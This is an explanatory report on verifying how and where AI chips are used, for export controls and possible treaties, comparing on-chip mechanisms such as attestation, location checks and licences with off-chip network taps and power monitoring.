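# Verifying AI compute on the chip or outside it, and the trust problem between chip suppliers and buyers

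## What has to be verified, and where the chip ends

Compute verification means checking how AI chips are used, or where they are, without relying on the owner's word. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Developers of leading AI models run thousands of these chips for months at a time. Governments can count and inspect hardware on that scale more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The checks can use security features inside the chips or separate devices placed around them. Which approach works better depends largely on who is checking whom.

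Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. Such totals are very uncertain because they start from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, works from trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad. It wants to know, for example, whether a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia is still there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first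 export.

The other case, so far hypothetical, is an agreement between the United States and China to stop developing or widely deploying any model that posed an unmanageable security risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists such a halt among the rules that states might want to verify. A state that stopped alone would fall behind the other, so neither has much reason to sign unless it can check that the other is complying.

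Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the chips and has to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. Under export control, the foreign buyer is always the prover and the supplier's government is the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under a treaty each state plays both roles at once. A government may also have to prove things about private companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both third-party and mutual verification, with the International Atomic Energy Agency inspecting many states and the Americans and Soviets inspecting each other.

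In practice, more than two parties handle any one chip. An American company designs it, a factory abroad makes it, and it may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. The buyer on the invoice may never run it. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The operator may not be the user either. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American firm or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

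US rules have begun to reflect this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that rents more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Even when a chip is at its licensed location, compliance can therefore depend on who uses it.

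These parties fear different things. The supplier's government fears that chips will be diverted to unauthorized users. The supplier fears losing foreign customers, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. An operator fears that monitoring its chips will also leak its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A state checking on a rival fears that the rival's engineers have rigged the chips to send false reports.

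### Four claims to check

A prover could break a halt on a dangerous model in several ways, and a verifier who guards against only some of them has not gained much. Baker and colleagues therefore split the job into four subgoals. They start from declarations, in which operators of large computing facilities confidentially report what they own and what they ran on it. The verifier then has to establish four claims:

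- 1.A: Declared work is as declared. A prover might report that its chips spent the spring serving a chatbot when they were training the forbidden model.
- 1.B: Declared work has the required properties. An operator might describe a model honestly and hope that nobody notices it failed a safety test or never had one.
- 2.A: Known data centres hold no undeclared work, such as a second training run tucked in beside the reported one.
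- 2.B: There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered stocks of chips that could do the same job.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place; that follows by logic alone. The uncertainty lies in how well the verifier can establish each claim. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the claim where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four. Suppose a verifier had a 95% chance of exposing a cheat on each of the first three and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The whole arrangement would then be worth about 20%, and further spending on the first three would buy almost nothing. (The estimate ignores a prover who spreads small violations across several claims.)

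Baker and colleagues apply all this only to large-scale computing, meaning work that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They exclude smaller work because a rule covering tens of AI chips would also have to cover gamers. About 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Harack and colleagues are more wary of a high threshold. They assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will learn to split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to cover small data centres too, which would mean more places to equip and inspect.

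Smuggling mostly concerns claim 2.B. The November rule on remote users also brings in part of 1.A, because BIS is now concerned with whom the computing serves. A halt by treaty would require verifying all four claims. It would also push rival states towards tracking chips, because power meters and network monitors can't help with a building the verifier doesn't know about. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

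Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence form a third family of verification methods, alongside features in chips and devices around them. These methods depend on people's loyalty and candour, and they fall outside the choice between on-chip and off-chip hardware.

### From silicon to building

A chip does its computing on a die, a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors. The chip also runs firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers can update most firmware after sale, but not the part stored in read-only memory, so a flaw there stays for the life of the chip. The chip sits on a circuit board with its memory and other components. Baker and colleagues call this board the accelerator, but here the term has its more common meaning, the chip itself. Several boards go into a server, a closed box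 that also holds ordinary processors and networking parts. A rack is a cabinet that holds a stack of servers. A cluster is a set of racks wired together so that they can share one job, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters.

Four security features inside the chip matter for verification. Manufacturers already ship versions of them for ordinary cybersecurity reasons.

Secure boot ensures that a chip starts up using only software signed by an approved party. The chip checks the digital signature on its firmware before running it, and altered firmware fails the check. Since firmware and the operating system constrain what the chip does from then on, a verifier could use secure boot to ensure, for example, that the chip always logs its work. The approving party is normally the chip's vendor, which suits a government checking on exports from its own companies much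 better than it suits a rival state. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer the power of approval to a verifier the parties choose.

The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its secret key and on which all its other security claims rest. A digital signature made with that key shows that a message came from this chip, as long as the key has never left it. Anyone who copied the key could imitate the chip from any computer, and the signatures would look genuine.

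Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. Typically, the verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip combines it with a fingerprint of its current software and signs the result. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. Because the random number is new each time, replaying an old answer doesn't work. The verifier can do all this remotely, without knowing where the machine is.

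Confidential computing runs work in a protected area of the chip that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Cloud customers use it to keep data from the cloud company. In verification, it could protect both sides. The prover supplies an encrypted model, the verifier supplies encrypted tests, and both read the program that will run the tests on the model. The hardware releases the data only to that program, and a signature confirms that the result came from it. This keeps the model's weights secret from the verifier and the test questions secret from the prover, who could otherwise prepare for them. If the program outputs only "pass" or "fail", very little else can leak. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique for AI safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

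These features all assume that nobody has opened the chip and changed it. Engineers distinguish three grades of protection against such tampering. Tamper-evident hardware shows a trace of any interference, which helps only if someone inspects it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference slow, difficult and expensive. Tamper-proof hardware prevents interference altogether or becomes useless when someone attempts it, but Harack and colleagues regard it as theoretical.

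### Where "on-chip" stops

The possible checks can be laid out from the die to the walls of the building:

| Place | Checks that could sit there | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Secure boot, attestation, confidential computing | On-chip |
| Board | Power sensor, second processor for security | Off-chip |
| Server | Tamper-evident casing, network tap on the cables leaving the box | Off-chip |
| Rack or cluster | Network taps on the links between racks | Off-chip |
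| Data centre | Recorder on traffic in and out, cameras, visiting inspectors | Off-chip |

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing over a cable. Off-chip checking usually also needs somewhere to analyse what the taps and sensors collect. One option is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help secure, where the verifier can re-run or test declared work.

US legislators have not drawn the table's line between verification on the chip and outside it. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition from the version that a House committee passed in March. That definition covers software, firmware and hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits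 at the buyer's site.

A guarantee processor is the hardest device to classify as on-chip or off-chip. It is a separate security processor, sealed in with an accelerator, that checks and may limit what the accelerator does. The main proposal of this kind is called FlexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor sits beside the AI chip, and a buyer who received the two in one sealed unit could fairly call it part of the chip. Baker and colleagues nevertheless class FlexHEGs as off-chip devices and keep "on-chip" for mechanisms that work entirely inside the AI chip. The reason, according to Harack and colleagues, is that the design moves the AI chip outside the trust boundary, meaning the set of parts that a verifier has to rely on. The check should then hold even if the GPU is an old model with no suitable security features, or one too complex for anybody to inspect.

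From here on, "on-chip verification" therefore means checking that relies on security features built into the AI chip itself. A check is on-chip if it would no longer work were those features to fail, which is a better criterion than its distance from the die.

Some methods then fall into an unexpected category. In ping-based location checks, trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method counts as on-chip, even though the servers and the clock are far from the chip, because a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could answer from an approved address while the chip worked elsewhere. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in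 Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are off-chip because they work the same whatever is in the box. Even confidential computing can be part of an off-chip scheme. Harack and colleagues note that only the facility that runs the tests strictly needs it, and the prover's own data centres can do without it.

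## The case for building verification into the chip

A power meter shows how hard a chip is working, and a network tap shows some of the data that enters and leaves it. An outside observer has to infer from these readings what the chip computed. Software running on the chip can read the code and data directly, so Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could end up with the smallest margin of error of any method. Direct access matters most when the operator is hiding something. Someone training a forbidden model could encode its weights to look like harmless output when they leave the cluster, but software on the chip could still examine them in memory.

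On-chip checks also travel with the chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data centre there for inspectors to see, then sent them on to China. Replicas can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China when the inspectors arrived, and that the men had set out non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers. A replica can't sign a message with the real chip's key, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking for that signature to confirm that the stickers are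 accurate.

Such a test requires no site visit, which makes it attractive to BIS, an agency with a small budget. Supporters also hope that better checks would allow narrower export controls. CNAS argues that Washington applies its rules to whole countries partly because officials can't tell who holds a chip after export or how it is being used.

In October 2023, BIS invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and said that chips with such features could be exempt from some export controls. Three months later, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance". Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2024, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described the resulting designs, and ways to attack them, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for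 Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They point out that in verification the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip, whereas ordinary chip security mostly protects the user from someone else.

### Certificates for completed work

A workload certificate is a signed record of what a chip ran. It might record which code and training data produced a model, or which model produced a piece of text. Baker and colleagues outline a four-step scheme by which a cluster could produce these certificates. The scheme relies on secure boot to ensure that the chips run system software the verifier accepts.

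1. The operator loads a job and attaches a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration states whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data.
2. The system software compares the declaration with what actually happens. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their updates to the weights, and the finished weights are the cluster's main output. If the supposed weights never take part in that exchange, the declaration is probably false.
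3. The software tests whether the model has the properties that the rules demand, perhaps by running a safety evaluation. Alternatively, it signs a log so that the verifier can run the tests later, using confidential computing or a trusted cluster.
4. The chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued, and the verifier asks for that count, signed. An operator who deletes an inconvenient certificate then has one fewer than the count.

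A verifier can also catch missing certificates by adding up the computing time they cover. Suppose the verifier knows that a data centre has 10,000 chips and that they ran continuously for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 18 million, the operator has to explain the other 3.6 million, which is 15 days of computing for the whole data centre. This method only works if the verifier already knows how many chips there are, so it doesn't help with hidden data centres.

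An operator might also wire uncertified chips into a certified cluster and run the forbidden computation on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip check whether its neighbours run the required software before exchanging data with them.

Less ambitious certificates would report only the amount of computing done. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that counts its clock cycles, or some other measure of activity, and signs the total. This would suit a rule based on the amount of computing, like the US executive order that once required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the total would reveal very little about the model, and an operator could split the job among several cloud companies so that no single total looked large.

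Developers have built and open-sourced a limited version of workload certificates. The comprehensive scheme, in which an operator can neither falsify nor omit a certificate, exists only as an outline. Its hardest step is probably recognizing what is in memory. Software on the chip can read all of it, but Baker and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised models and data as an open research problem. The claim that on-chip checks could achieve the smallest margin of error therefore depends on somebody solving that problem.

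### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks require much less of the chip, and they are further along in development. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) prefers to locate chips by measuring network delay rather than by using GPS. GPS can be accurate to within a few metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an attacker can fake them for about $200. Delay measurements are much less precise but harder to fake.

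The servers that send the challenge and time the signed reply are called "landmarks", and their locations are known. Most AI chips can't communicate over the internet on their own, so an ordinary processor beside the chip passes it the landmark's random number and sends back the signature. An undated outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 such measurements and using the fastest. Congestion and detours can only slow a reply, so the fastest one gives the tightest limit on how far the chip can be from the landmark.

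If a landmark in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be in the same city and gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling each way. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. The southern tip of Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is about 1,970 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A radio link would be faster, but even at the speed of light, a chip that replies within 6 milliseconds can be at most 900 kilometres away.

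A smuggler could leave a relay in Singapore to answer for the chip. But without the chip's key, the relay would have to forward each random number to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was farther away.

The result proves that something holding the chip's key replied from inside that circle. The circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the chip may not be in Singapore, and the result doesn't show who uses the chip or for what. The proof of location also fails if the owner has copied the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by the quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

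A slow reply is harder to interpret than a fast one. If the chip in Singapore took 20 milliseconds to answer, the limit on its distance would be 2,000 kilometres, just enough to reach Hainan, but the delay might come from a busy network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. That would be hard on honest owners with poor connections, so the undated outline recommends repeating the test over hours or days before flagging a chip.

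Verifiers can get tighter estimates by learning how fast signals usually travel in a region, but those estimates are less secure. Suppose ordinary internet traffic around a landmark covers only 100 kilometres per millisecond because of detours and congestion. Verifiers using that speed would take a 6-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip was 300 kilometres away. A smuggler who rented dark fibre (unused cable) could get the same round-trip time from almost 600 kilometres away. That would make the calibrated estimate wrong without breaking the limit set by physics. The smuggler might also break into the landmarks and alter their clocks, so verifiers usually use many landmarks to keep a few false readings from changing the result.

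The physical limit is good enough to exclude a country a few thousand kilometres away, but much less useful near a border. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low, and IAPS puts it at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The undated outline cites two experiments that came within 100 kilometres, one using 80 landmarks in Europe and the other using 450 in the United States. Taiwan's west coast is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a verifier would need good landmark coverage there too.

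The method works only on chips that are switched on and connected. It can't detect diversion from a ship or a warehouse until somebody plugs the chip in, and some operators deliberately keep their data centres disconnected from the internet.

Delay-based location checks are the only mechanism described here that has been demonstrated on a leading AI chip. The prototype ran on Nvidia's H100, and Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it used rented Google servers as landmarks, so a verifier may not need to build many of its own. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing a version, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks of some kind. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year,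 which they consider low compared with the profit margins of the major chip makers.

### Licences that run out

A verifier who learns that a chip is in the wrong country still needs a way to restrict its use. Offline licensing would provide one. The chip's operator would need a licence, which is a signed digital file that authorizes a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip would count the computation, and when the licence ran out, the chip would stop working or slow down until it received another.

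The design turns a chip off when no new licence arrives, so it doesn't depend on an "off" signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send such a signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building without an internet connection. A chip hidden this way won't receive a new licence either. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection, because its owner can fetch the licence on another machine and carry it over.

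O'Gara and colleagues describe how to stop owners from cheating with licences. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner can't alter, so a forged licence fails. Each new licence has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers. The licence also names the chip it is for, so an owner can't buy one licence and use it on a thousand chips. A thief could still attack the meter or the part that slows the chip.

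The issuer has to choose what a licence counts. Petrie favours clock cycles, which are easy to track and rise roughly in line with the computing used in training. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes about 3.9 quadrillion in 30 days, so a month's licence would authorize that many. A smuggler who stole the chip on the first day would have a month of full use. A one-day licence would limit him to at most a day, but honest owners would need 30 times as many renewals and any interruption in the renewal service would affect them more.

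The restriction needn't apply to the whole chip. CNAS describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would let a buyer run smaller jobs but not train a leading model. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that this limit would be enough on its own. An attacker who tampered with just a few chips could use them to carry updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate, and developers are getting better at training across slow connections.

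Intel already runs a similar scheme, On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on certain Intel chips. This shows that licensing can work commercially, but Intel's customers, unlike smugglers, are known companies with contracts to lose. Research on licensing as a way to govern AI chips is at an early stage, and the proposed designs have not been built.

A compliance-locked chip would go further and run only permitted work. It could be built by combining licences with workload certificates, so that the verifier renews a licence only after receiving certificates that show compliance. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) quotes Tim Fist of CNAS, who gave the example of a rule that would let a developer deploy a model only after running a particular evaluation and scoring above a threshold.

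Compliance-locking would help a treaty's verifier confirm that there are no hidden data centres, which is the hardest claim to check from outside. A hidden cluster of locked chips couldn't produce acceptable certificates and would soon be useless. The verifier would still have to find any factory making chips without the lock, and perhaps older clusters too. Baker and colleagues expect this to require inspections, satellite images or intelligence work.

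### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

A chip with one meter and one licence check has two obvious places to attack. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that used security hardware already on chips, because it would be the fastest option to deploy. He acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat that design. His 2025 proposal instead scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which checks licences independently.

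Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number and sends it, normally through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. At zero, it disables a small piece of the chip's essential logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right.

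One blocked switch is enough to make the chip's results wrong, so a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic packed beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The thief would also need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, and the components on advanced chips are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

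The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Each is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use fewer than 4 trillion numbers, so the chance that a new number matches an old one is below one in 10²⁵.

The blocks take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

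Petrie's main design also has no secret on the chip for an owner to extract. A location check needs a private key because the chip has to prove its identity, but Petrie's block only has to recognize the authorizer, which it can do with a public key wired into the circuit. The drawback is that the authorizer can't tell which chip produced a random number. An owner of licensed chips could pass along requests from a smuggled one, and the authorizer would have to notice that the owner was asking for too many licences. A variant in which each block shares its own secret with the authorizer could tie a licence to one chip, but the chip would then hold a secret again. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on the same chip so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the rest.

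The design is meant mainly to stop a covert, billion-dollar project by a non-state group to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a further goal. The paper reports no working chip and no test of the blocks, so its claims about resistance to attack are estimates from the design. Chip companies would have to agree to include the blocks, and chips containing them would take years to reach the market and longer to replace older hardware. A flaw in the blocks could also disable chips in lawful use.

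### Who holds the key

Whoever controls the licences for a country's AI chips can shut down much of its AI industry, with or without a good reason. Losing every copy of the signing key in Petrie's scheme would also permanently stop all the chips that depended on it, so he proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places.

CNAS acknowledges that governments have a poor record with security chips. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip was meant to improve security but had a back door that gave officials access to private data. CNAS offers Apple's Secure Enclave as a better model, since it blocks unauthorized software on iPhones and MacBooks while protecting the owner's privacy. The comparison is limited because an iPhone, unlike the proposed chips, doesn't need a foreign government's signature every month to keep working.

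Certificates and location checks carry less of this risk because they only report, but they could easily be used for enforcement. IAPS itself suggests that regulators could disable chips whose location they can't verify, and compares this to printer cartridges that work only in one region.

One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve each licence. Petrie suggests dividing control of the signing key so that no single thief can issue licences, and Baker and colleagues cite multi-party approval as a protection against abusive enforcement. But if *k* out of *n* key holders must sign each licence, any *k* of them can license forbidden work, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can shut down permitted work by refusing to sign.

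| Signatures needed | Holders who could license forbidden work | Holders who could shut down permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so a rule that makes one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With only two rivals, either each can license its own chips, which makes the lock worthless, or each can switch off the other's. A third holder solves this in theory, but that holder would then decide every serious dispute, and the rivals would have to find somebody they both trusted. O'Gara and colleagues largely leave it to policymakers to decide who should issue licences. Multi-party approval seems even less suited to export control, because the supplier's government would have to give up sole control of its own lock.

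Baker and colleagues also suggest licences that the verifier can see but not veto. A small, known group of the prover's own chips would approve all licence requests, and the verifier would monitor everything going in and out of those chips. Suppose a country declared 50,000 chips, each needing one licence a month, and the approving chips issued 60,000 licences in a month. The verifier would know that about 10,000 chips were missing from the declaration, but it couldn't switch any of them off.

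This arrangement deals with the abuse better than shared keys do, because no foreign party can withhold a licence. A rival could still cut off the supply of licences by destroying the approving chips, so Baker and colleagues recommend keeping backups in highly secure places. The arrangement also gives up enforcement, because a state that decided to break the agreement openly could go on licensing itself. The others would have a warning and whatever time remained to respond. That may be enough for a treaty meant mainly to detect violations, but it does much less for a supplier's government that wants smuggled chips to stop working. The verifier would also have to watch the approving chips by means outside the chip, using a network tap or guards at the door.

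## The case for separate devices around the chip

Designers of AI chips want them to be as fast as possible and keep most of the design secret from competitors. A separate checking device doesn't need maximum speed or a secret design. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report on FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that a checking processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its designers could publish the full design without revealing trade secrets. Outsiders could then search the design for back doors and compare it with scans of randomly chosen devices. This would be far harder for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

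Separate devices can also work with chips that are already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to add new checking hardware to all leading accelerators, and that older chips would take roughly three or four more years to drop out of leading-edge development. A device on a cable or a power line can be installed without either delay. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) aims to use parts that manufacturers already sell and to install them within weeks or months.

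### Taps on the cables

A data centre has two main kinds of network. The front-end network connects the servers to the outside world and carries requests, answers and files. The back-end networks carry the numbers that chips exchange while working together on one model, along with traffic to storage.

The front end is easier to monitor because it carries much less data. Cankaya's overview uses the example of 200,000 GPUs that handle 17 billion requests a day, or about one request per GPU per second. If each request and its answer totalled 10 kilobytes, the front end would carry about 10 kilobytes per second for each GPU. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second, which is about 90 million times as fast. Real front-end traffic also includes file transfers and maintenance, and Cankaya lists its make-up as an open question.

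Cankaya suggests drawing a boundary around a pod of a few hundred accelerators and tapping only the front-end links that cross it. At each link, an optical splitter sends part of the light down a second fibre. The splitter consists only of fused strands of glass, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. A small processor at the end of the second fibre hashes the traffic.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. A prover who hands over a hash today has therefore committed to the data without showing it. The rest of the procedure depends on this:

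1. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It doesn't interpret the contents, which keeps its circuits simple.
2. The hashes go to the verifier over a fibre that is also split, so the prover receives the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes represents. One entry might claim that certain hashes cover the answer to a particular chatbot request.
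4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own facility.
5. These computers check that the data gives the committed hashes, re-run the declared work, and test whether the rules allowed it. If they find no problem, they release little more than a list of the hashes they checked.

A prover who can't produce the data fails the check outright. If the data matches its hash but the re-run gives a different output, the prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate.

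The verifier needs to check only a tiny share of the records. If a fraction *p* of them is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a cheat if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

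The size of the data centre hardly matters, because three thousand checks are about as informative for 17 billion requests as for 17 million. But the formula assumes that every check on a false record exposes it, and ensuring that is much harder than picking records at random.

Cankaya also assumes that states want to cheat in secret. Cheating then isn't worth it if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the gain. If a state would lose 20 times as much from getting caught as it hoped to gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 5% would deter it.

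Network taps are already common in other industries. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and about 100 American service providers use a passive probe for court-ordered wiretaps. A state hiding a training run would try harder to get data past a tap than most users of those networks would. It might hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. An "active warden" removes such messages by rewriting headers and evening out timing. Researchers at Rice University built one, called NetWarden, on a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has made.

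Data could also leave by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jammers could realistically hold such channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but sending out a 1,000-byte answer from a forbidden model would take only eight seconds. These defences therefore work much better against moving a model out than against using a forbidden one.

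*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) combines the tap and the warden in one design that neither side has to take on trust. An April version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), calls it a "Secure Gateway Device" and estimates how much storage the records would need. The design is schematic, and engineers still have to build it and try to break it.

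Training is harder to tap than inference. A training run may occupy a whole cluster, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around all of it or tap the back-end links. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between racks miss traffic between chips in the same rack. Capturing all back-end traffic would also be expensive, so Cankaya proposes recording random links at random times, so that the prover can't predict what will be recorded.

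The engineering firm Amodo Design has compared tap technologies by signal loss, reliability and added delay. It is also studying whether passive splitters work on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. Every splitter diverts some light from the receiver, and a fast link may not tolerate the loss. If splitters don't work at these speeds, verifiers may be limited to front-end taps for some time.

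A separate device can also restrict the traffic instead of recording it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips that run a finished model (inference) need much less contact outside their own small group. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. In 2026, Amodo used network cards with their own processors to build a prototype limiter for a tray, the drawer that holds a few chips in a rack. A limiter is simpler than a tap because nobody has to analyse the traffic, but it can't show which model the chips are running.

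### Power and heat

Work done inside the boundary uses electricity even if its results never cross a tapped cable. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 10,000 of them at full load need at least 12 megawatts of power and a cooling system that can remove as much heat. To hide that work, an operator who tampered with the power meter would also have to falsify the temperature and flow readings for the cooling water. Antennas near the servers could add a third measurement, because fast-changing currents give off faint radio signals that vary with the chip's activity.

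In what Baker and colleagues call "compute accounting", a verifier uses such readings to estimate how much computing took place, then checks whether the declared work adds up to the same total. Suppose the 10,000 chips used 8,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared jobs, measures their power use and concludes that all the declared jobs together should have needed 6,500 megawatt-hours. The unexplained 1,500 megawatt-hours could have kept about 1,700 chips running at full load all month.

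The operator might reply that its software was inefficient. Chips draw power while they wait for data, so a badly written program can use a lot of electricity for little computing. A dishonest operator could declare a wasteful program, run an efficient version, and use the time saved for a hidden job. The verifier therefore needs an estimate of how efficiently the declared work could have run, as well as the operator's claim about how efficiently it ran. Baker and colleagues list this estimate, and the power pattern that should go with it, among unsolved research problems.

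Early tests suggest that such readings contain useful information. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Cankaya's overview describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used the language model Claude to classify jobs as training or inference and sort models by size, based on data on power, temperature, clock speed, memory and chip utilization. But the utilization and memory figures normally come from software on the monitored machine, which a dishonest operator could alter, so the demonstration doesn't show how much a verifier could learn from power and heat alone.

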